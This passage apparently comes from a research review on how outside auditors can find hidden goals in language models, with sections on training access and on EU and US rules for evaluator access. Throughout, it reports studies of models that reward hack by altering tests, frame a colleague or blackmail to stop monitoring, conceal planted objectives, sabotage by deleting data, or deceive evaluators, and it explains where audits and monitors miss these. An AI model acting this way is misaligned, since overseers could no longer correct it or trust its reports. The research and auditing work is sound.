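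The method also relies on fine-tuned copies as substitutes for the original model. To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. A gap near zero on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the documents might not have had their intended effect.

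The study does not test whether reward is the model's final goal. Its definition deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. To distinguish them by the standard of *Discovering Agents*, an auditor would have to stop approval from affecting whether the model is modified, make sure the model believed this, and see whether it still followed the grader.

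### Training with the loophole open and closed

Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a loophole. Both had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in this case by altering the tests. For one feature of coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to hack. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This is good evidence that the extra training increased reward-seeking. But the comparison was with models that had received no extra training, so reinforcement learning on tasks without a loophole might have had some of the same effect.

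A better control is to repeat the training with the loophole closed. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute did this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They wanted to reproduce a November 2025 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

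In one set of runs, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then on difficult programming problems where all three worked. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Both Olmo models learned the hacks, but neither gpt-oss model did. The researchers then tested whether the Olmo models would try to expand their own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of trials with one seed and 39% with the other. The 32-billion-parameter model did so in 25% and 15%.

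The smaller model became slightly more misaligned even in the control run, where the loophole was closed and it could not hack. Comparing the model that could hack only with its untrained version would therefore have overstated the effect of hacking. On the overall misalignment score, which averages several tests, the increase over the control was clear for the 32-billion-parameter model but less certain for the smaller one.

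In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. They made five runs for each condition and scored each finished model on ten measures of misalignment. Models that learned to hack scored higher than models trained on a version with the loopholes closed. But when the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack and scored about as low as models that never learned to hack. The same cheating can therefore lead to different levels of misalignment, depending on how the training instructions describe it.

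The researchers then tested whether changing the model's earlier training data would have the same protective effect. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, no other gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

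Part of this increase was present before reinforcement learning began. The documents alone made the model more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. Without the blackmail test, the difference between the two groups of hacking models was smaller but still significant (p = 0.016). An auditor who had only asked the model what it thought of hacking would have predicted the wrong direction.

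Another experiment shows that two parts of training can together produce an effect that neither produces alone. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Only training a model on these documents did not make its answers to ethical questions much more consequentialist, and neither did only teaching it to reward hack. Doing both changed its answers substantially. Removing either would have prevented most of the change, so it would be misleading to attribute it to just one of them.

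### From the average effect of a recipe to one model

Experiments like these estimate what a training recipe does on average, so they narrow the possible answers to the counterfactual question about one particular model but don't settle it.

Suppose 80% of models acquire a goal when trained with some suspect data, and 30% acquire it without that data. Of every 100 models trained with the data, 80 have the goal. At most 30 of them would have acquired it anyway, so at least 50 have it because of the data. Only 70 of the 100 would have lacked the goal without the data, so at most 70 of the 80 have it because of the data. For a model picked at random from the 80, the probability that it would have lacked the goal without the data is between 62.5% and 87.5%.

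Even these bounds assume that the auditor knows the two rates, and estimating them takes many training runs. If five models trained without the data all lack the goal, the true rate of the goal among such models could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five runs of a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 problems are practical, but nobody is likely to repeat the full training of a leading model five times for an audit.

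Even an auditor who could repeat the original run with the same random choices would have to decide what to replace the suspect part of training with. Deleting a set of tasks also shortens training, while closing their loopholes leaves the rest of the training setup the same. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so one early change can alter almost everything it later trains on. The repeated run may then differ from the original for reasons that have little to do with the suspect tasks.

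Training can also contain redundant causes, just as networks contain redundant parts. If a hundred tasks each reward a model for pleasing the grader, removing any one of them may change nothing. Retraining without whole groups of them would help, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

Smaller models are cheaper to retrain, but the evidence that their results apply to larger models is mixed. Among the models that learned to hack from synthetic documents, the smaller Olmo framed a colleague more often than the larger one. When the prompt described the hacks instead, the larger model framed a colleague more often, in 27% of trials against 18%. Anthropic had reported that synthetic documents alone did not increase misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues found an increase in two of their four models. Jose and Stastny report that the instructions that protected their model had no measurable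 benefit in the British team's experiments. A small retraining experiment can therefore suggest a cause to look for in a large model, but an auditor should hesitate to use it to estimate the effect there.

When Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it could not identify a single root cause. But it found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, and suggested that changes to its training environments were responsible. Comparing successive models provides weaker evidence than a controlled retraining, because new models usually differ from old ones in many other ways.

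### What checkpoints, training data and logs can show

When retraining is too expensive, an auditor can study the original training run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators do this routinely. Apollo Research intends to conduct such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal's success. Its argument concerns models that covertly pursue their own goals. To escape detection, such a model must misbehave only when nobody can catch it, and auditors must be unable to understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A finished model might meet both conditions even though an earlier checkpoint did not. Apollo Research considers this likely but is very uncertain.

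The proposal describes three types of assessment, which need increasingly different kinds of access.

| Assessment | What the evaluator examines | A question about origin that it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | The behaviour and written reasoning of saved versions | When did the tendency appear? |
| Data inspection | Example answers, training tasks, reward signals and the model's attempts at the tasks | Did training reward the tendency? |
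| Process review | A record of what developers noticed and how they responded | Did developers remove the tendency or only its visible signs? |

Checkpoint evaluations can rule out some explanations by timing alone. If a tendency was present before the model saw the suspect data, those data did not create it, although they may have strengthened it. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Neither arrangement requires access to the training data. Developers already do some of this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first Anthropic model family to have a live alignment assessment during training, which revealed a tendency to take seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas.

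When a tendency appears in one checkpoint and is gone by the next, training may have removed it, or the model may have learned to hide it. A review of the training process can help distinguish the two. If developers notice that a model has started to cheat, they might repair the faulty grader and restart from a checkpoint before the cheating began, or they might add examples of more acceptable reasoning and continue training. Apollo Research worries that repeating the second response often enough would amount to training the model to make its reasoning look good. Each decision might be sensible on its own, so reviewers would see the pattern only in a record of all of them. Nobody yet knows how much pressure on the model's reasoning is acceptable.

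Auditors can inspect the training data to check whether the suspect behaviour occurred in training and earned a reward. A model that pretends to comply in an artificial test is less alarming than one that did so repeatedly on real training tasks and received high scores for it. The data can also help auditors distinguish a local fault, such as one bad set of examples, from a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo Research suspects that developers have an incentive to find local faults, because those are easier to fix. But finding a plausible cause in the data does not establish that it produced the goal. Thousands of other examples may have contributed, and an auditor who knows what goal to look for will often find something that seems to encourage it.

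Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can be used to identify the subject from them. An auditor with two checkpoints might use this to check whether the training records omit something. The finding concerns narrow fine-tuning, so it may not extend to long, varied training.

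Full training records are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. Developers can protect data by keeping it on their own computers and limiting how much leaves, but for ideas they have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements. A first project could use an old training run, or the evaluator could send questions for a language model to apply to the data, with only the scores sent back to the evaluator.

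Apollo Research also suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the training data used between them. This would also make a controlled experiment much cheaper. The developer could restart training from the earlier checkpoint several times, with and without the suspect tasks, and see how often the tendency returns. These runs would share the real model's history up to that point, so they would be better evidence about that model than new runs of a smaller one.

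## Blind audits of models with planted goals

An auditor may fail to settle a claim even with enough access to do so. Researchers use blind audits, also called auditing games, to measure how often this happens. These work like the sandbagging game, except that the auditors look for a planted goal or habit instead of a hidden ability. The researchers who planted it know the right answer, so they can score the auditors, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

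### One hidden objective and four teams

Much of this work follows a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from *reward models*, a kind of automated grader, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a later and much larger study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that one technique that worked was checking which features of a sparse autoencoder were active.

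Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, because one team may be more skilled than another. The same people can't repeat the audit, since they already know the answer. To get around this, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) described having AI agents repeat the same audit many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

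The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, which supports giving auditors more than query access. But Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the rates may not be representative. Searching the training data is also likely to work unusually well on a planted goal, because somebody had to put material about the goal into the data. If a goal arises from badly designed rewards, the training data may not mention it.

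### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Many of the behaviours are habits more than goals, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly peppy, but a few are closer to goals, such as wanting the user to become emotionally attached.

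The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of discouraging the model from confessing. To plant it, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model showed it. To discourage confessions, they trained the model either on replies rewritten to reveal nothing or with KTO, which also penalises the replies that did confess. KTO reduced confessions more than training on the rewritten replies alone.

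The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every set-up it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of text), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of the 13 set-ups. The table shows some of the average success rates.

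| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Supplies the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
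| The same three techniques without scaffolding | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Provides results from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a second AI model writes a varied set of inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once. The three best tools need no access to activations or weights, but they do require the auditor to control the format of the model's input. Auditors couldn't use them if a company offered only an ordinary chat window.

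The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into likely next words. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On demonstration-trained models with the same training against confessions, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for demonstration-trained ones.

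Since the four groups are the same size, these changes almost cancel out. But honesty steering, which did badly everywhere, lowers the average. The other four white-box tools average about 3 points above ordinary chat.

With only 14 behaviours, a single one can change an average substantially. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. That result adds nearly 6 percentage points to the oracles' average for the model's group. The agent didn't need access to the model's internals, though, since scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote user messages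 in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

The best tool's score also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the demonstration-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce that material when asked to continue a document. Text completion might not reveal a goal that a model acquired in some other way.

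### Why a tool can find evidence that the agent misses

The agent in AuditBench often did worse when given an extra tool, though an ideal auditor never would, since it could ignore the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents may underuse a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably exposes certain behaviours, but the agent found these in only about 15% of runs. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

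A tool can also distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often claimed faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, honesty steering lowered scores by 11 points and Petri lowered them by 5.

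Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The Petri summaries for another model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

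This problem also occurs without white-box tools. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage. An automated agent tested these models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

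The agent had flagged nearly all the incriminating transcripts individually. But even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and the agent lost track of the clear cases of sabotage when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Deeper access to the models would not have prevented this failure, because the transcripts already contained the evidence the audit needed.

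### Finding planted flaws in clinical models

Queries alone were enough in a much simpler setting. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict how patients would fare after six months. They made three flawed copies of each. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It did not know which had flaws, and it could only submit patients' details and see the predictions.

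Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three runs on each model gave the same result, so this amounts to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80 to 99%. A script the researchers wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but they knew which three kinds to look for. Astra's instructions also named those three kinds, without mentioning that anyone had planted one.

Astra was much less reliable when it reported that something was wrong. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but a regulator who didn't know whether a model had a serious flaw could not treat Astra's list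 as proof of one.

In a secondary test, Astra also had the weights of two neural networks. Its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone. Both networks were clean, so the test measured how well Astra could describe a model, not whether weights help to find a flaw. The flawed copies could not have tested that fairly, because the researchers' software added each flaw to the model's output and left the weights unchanged.

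*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, did put the flaws into the weights. Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients and planted an artificial relationship in some of them. Being able to run calculations mattered more to Astra's success than having the weights. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with queries alone. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it succeeded in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457 weights.

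Auditors should not expect the same from language models, which are harder to test. A stroke model takes 25 numbers and returns one, so an auditor can change a single input, hold the rest fixed and measure the effect exactly. It also cannot recognise that it is being tested. The flaws were large and common too. The smallest planted subgroup held about 6% of patients, so a random sample of 50 patients would include at least one member about 95% of the time. A language model's hidden behaviour may appear on one input in ten thousand, and the auditor may have to read the reply closely to notice it. The difficulty with false alarms probably carries over better, because a language model has many more oddities for an auditor to report.

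### Models that explain themselves, stay silent or mislead

White-box tools may have added so little in AuditBench because the tools are weak, or because planted behaviours are unusually easy to draw out in conversation, leaving the tools little to add. If the second explanation is right, white-box access could be far more useful on a model whose goal arose in ordinary training and never shows up in its responses.

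Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite facts that played no part, and a third learned no explanation. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

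The study includes a limit on how much a white-box tool can help an ideal auditor predict a model's decisions. The tool can raise the share of correct predictions by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that its output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the queries and the explanation. A gain of 10 percentage points requires I to be at least 0.02. If a model truthfully explains its whole rule, I is close to zero, so even a perfect tool would add almost nothing.

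The table shows the average share of correct predictions. *Relevance patching*, the best white-box method, uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision.

| What the auditor had | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
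| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they were misleading, asking made the auditor do worse, and relevance patching did best. This is what the second explanation predicts. But relevance patching improved on the ten decisions alone by about 4 to 6 points in all three columns, so misleading explanations did not make it any more useful. When the auditor had only three decisions, the gain was about 10 points if the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

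The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which fact a text was about, whether or not the rule used that fact, while gradient methods reflected whether the fact affected the decision. This fits the causal ladder, since a gradient approximates the result of a small intervention, while the logit lens only reads what the model's activations contain. But using gradients isn't enough by itself, since a method that combined them with a sparse autoencoder did no better than the ten decisions alone.

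The auditors in this experiment could not choose their own questions. Auditors who chose their own might learn more from queries, which would leave less for white-box tools to add. The models were also small, and their rules were much simpler than a goal would be.

### How much the planting method matters

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in language models with about a billion parameters. One was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that different versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. White-box tools still worked far better on some versions than on others. The most realistic method, which mixed the habit into the data from the model's original training, usually produced some of the hardest versions to read.

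The researchers then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of cases for these imitators, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The tools also generally worked best when the investigator could compare a model with a version from before the habit was planted, which auditors of real models often don't have.

Planted behaviours may therefore make white-box tools look better than they are. This complicates the second explanation, because a goal that arose in training might be harder to find both in conversation and in the activations. The study cannot show where the difficulty would increase more. An investigator who read only its models' ordinary outputs found almost nothing, so realistic training could hardly have made that investigator less successful.

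Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a realistic test model should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking reasoning, besides having the behaviour mixed into ordinary data. In their tests, 80 of the models from Pando scored only 46.7% of the normal value on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. When they retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damaged models. This is a correlation, and in another set of models the pattern depended on the behaviour.

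That other set had biases in medical reasoning, such as a preference for low doses when the patient was Asian. An AI agent audited 163 versions. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. The success of audits without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning. This is good evidence that conversation works when a model's reasoning mentions its bias. Wang and colleagues did not train the models to reason in any particular way about the biases, so they had not built in this openness.

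### Weak tools or easy conversations

AuditBench gives some evidence that white-box tools are weak. As document-trained models confessed less, the tools went from raising the success rate to lowering it. If the tools had added little only because conversation was so easy, they should have become more useful instead. However, the researchers refined the tools on models with the weaker training against confessions, so the tools may have suited those models best. The agent's limits may also partly explain the result. Much more capable models than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may depend less on how a tool presents its results.

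Pando and the medical biases support the second explanation, but it cannot fully account for the results, because some planted goals, such as the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied, are very hard to find by conversation. On balance, the case that current tools are weak is stronger. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. All of these audits used behaviours that researchers had planted, so we do not yet know how much of the result comes from goals being easy to find by conversation.

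An experiment to separate the two would compare goals with different origins:

1. Train one group of models with a loophole in their tasks, so that some learn to seek reward, and a control group with the loophole closed.
2. Plant the same goal in other copies of the original model, using both documents and demonstrations.
3. Select models from the two groups that act on the goal equally often and have similar general abilities.
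4. Have blind auditors investigate every model, some with queries alone and others with white-box tools as well, giving both the same budget and letting them choose their own questions.

Suppose auditors with queries alone find the goal in 60% of the planted models and 30% of the others. If white-box tools raise those rates to 65% and 55%, tests on the planted models alone would understate the tools' value. If the rates rise only to 65% and 35%, either the tools are weak on both groups or the auditors are using them badly. To tell which, a judge who knows the goal could check whether the tools' output contained evidence of it.

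The experiment would need many separately trained models, because repeated audits of one model tend to give the same answer. Training goals into the models is the expensive part, but blind auditors could start with the reward-hacking models and controls already trained by Golechha and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny.

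## The access that laws, codes and company agreements provide

In a blind audit, the researchers who plant the goal also decide what the auditors may see and change. For the leading commercial models, the developer mostly decides this. An outside evaluator gets access through a legal power, a code that companies have signed or a private agreement, and the developer can refuse more easily under some of these than under others.

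### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks, but the companies can do this testing themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and may request access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual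 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention activations, weights or fine-tuning. Its phrase "other technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them, though a company could contest that. Only the Commission can demand access under the article, so an independent evaluator who suspects a model has a hidden goal cannot do so unless the Commission appoints them.

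The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show compliance with Article 55. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they searched and found no suitable evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions in the Code's Appendix 3. For example, evaluators must check how well safeguards work under attack, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

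The Code is relevant to a model's goals because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, points out that Appendix 3 also requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. Under the same appendix, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next words). Whether evaluators get access to these internals therefore depends largely on who decides what is appropriate.

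American state laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives independent evaluators a right to test a model, so a company can comply without letting them see the model's internals.

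Congress has considered going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. An August article in Fortune (2026) supported the earlier version because it would create a market for independent verification. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would expand access the most by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

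For now, the US government tests models under agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press argues that these tests concentrate on national security and are not independent of industry influence. The government also has a framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost no outsiders know what the framework contains, even though officials released 132 pages of records to the campaign group Protect Democracy.

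### Three levels of access

The Code does not define "appropriate" access precisely. A company can meet the standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. The table summarises what an evaluator receives at each level, and each level includes everything in the one before. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the last column is inferred from the experiments in earlier sections.

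| Level | What the evaluator receives | Claims about goals it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries to the model, its saved checkpoints and a helpful-only version; written reasoning; safety filters that can be switched off; a summary of training topics; at least 20 business days | The model misbehaves in some situation. A tendency first appeared between two checkpoints |
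| AL2, state of the art | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model samples words; log-probabilities; detailed descriptions of internal tests | The model is hiding an ability. A rare behaviour is likely to appear at scale |
| AL3, more innovative | Full access to activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | An internal state influences what the model does. Training data may have encouraged a tendency |

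AL3 gives an evaluator enough access to run the steering experiments, with random directions for comparison. But even AL3 does not let an evaluator repeat part of the training with different data, which is the most direct way to test where a goal came from.

AL1 gives more than the phrase "black-box" suggests. It includes checkpoints and lets an evaluator read the model's reasoning, though not edit it.

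Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. They put full access to activations and gradients in AL3, beyond the current state of the art, because they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Apollo Research interprets Appendix 3 to mean that adequate access for a company's own staff includes activations and gradients. If that reading is right, AL2 could give outside evaluators less access than the Code expects a company's own staff to have.

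Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for the largest ones. This scaling makes sense for dangerous abilities, which usually take a lot of training to acquire. It suits goals less well because a little fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies while leaving its abilities almost the same. Auditors may need deeper access for a minor update that changes how a model responds to oversight than for a large improvement in mathematics.

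They also warn that one kind of access cannot always replace another. An evaluator who has all the training data but no white-box access may still miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). A company that gives evaluators a week also has little reason to hand over thousands of pages of documents, since nobody will have time to read them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale with confusingly similar names. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit of a whole company. The level depends on access, but also on how long the auditors stay, whom they can interview and how much they have to rely on the company's own statements.

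| Level | Access and duration | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, plus logits and some documents, for weeks or a few months | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews, for months | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
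| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and authority to examine anything, for several years | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

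The paper, published in January 2026, described AAL-1 as already achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

An AAL-1 audit could support a claim that a model misbehaved in particular tests, but auditors might have to accept the company's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, auditors can check samples of the logs and use the model's internals to look for sandbagging. They also develop statistical signatures to check that the model they audit is the one the company deploys. AAL-3 adds the records needed to investigate where a goal came from.

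Most of the increase in confidence concerns the company's honesty. An AAL-4 audit is meant to detect a secret training run even if the company is determined to hide it. But even an honest company could open everything to its auditors and still not know whether its model has a hidden goal, because the methods for finding one are unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges at AAL-3 that alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. A statement that a model passed a "very high assurance" audit could therefore mislead readers who think it applies to the model's goals.

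### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far outsiders' access falls short of what laws presume. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments using a five-step scale of access that rises from behavioural tests through documents, grey-box access and white-box access to verification by the state. For each instrument, A is the level implied by the evidence it accepts, and V is the highest level routinely available to outside evaluators under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. The *audit gap* is the distance from V to A.

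They coded an instrument green if V was at least as high as A, amber if V was lower but protected forms of access could close the gap, and red if evaluators did not yet have the necessary access at scale. Most instruments were amber and none was entirely green. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, came closest to green because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

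They also sort safety claims by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

This agrees well with the theorems about query-only testing. It omits claims that a model lacks an ability, which developers often make and fine-tuning can test. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that interpretability, though needed, is too immature to close the gap by itself.

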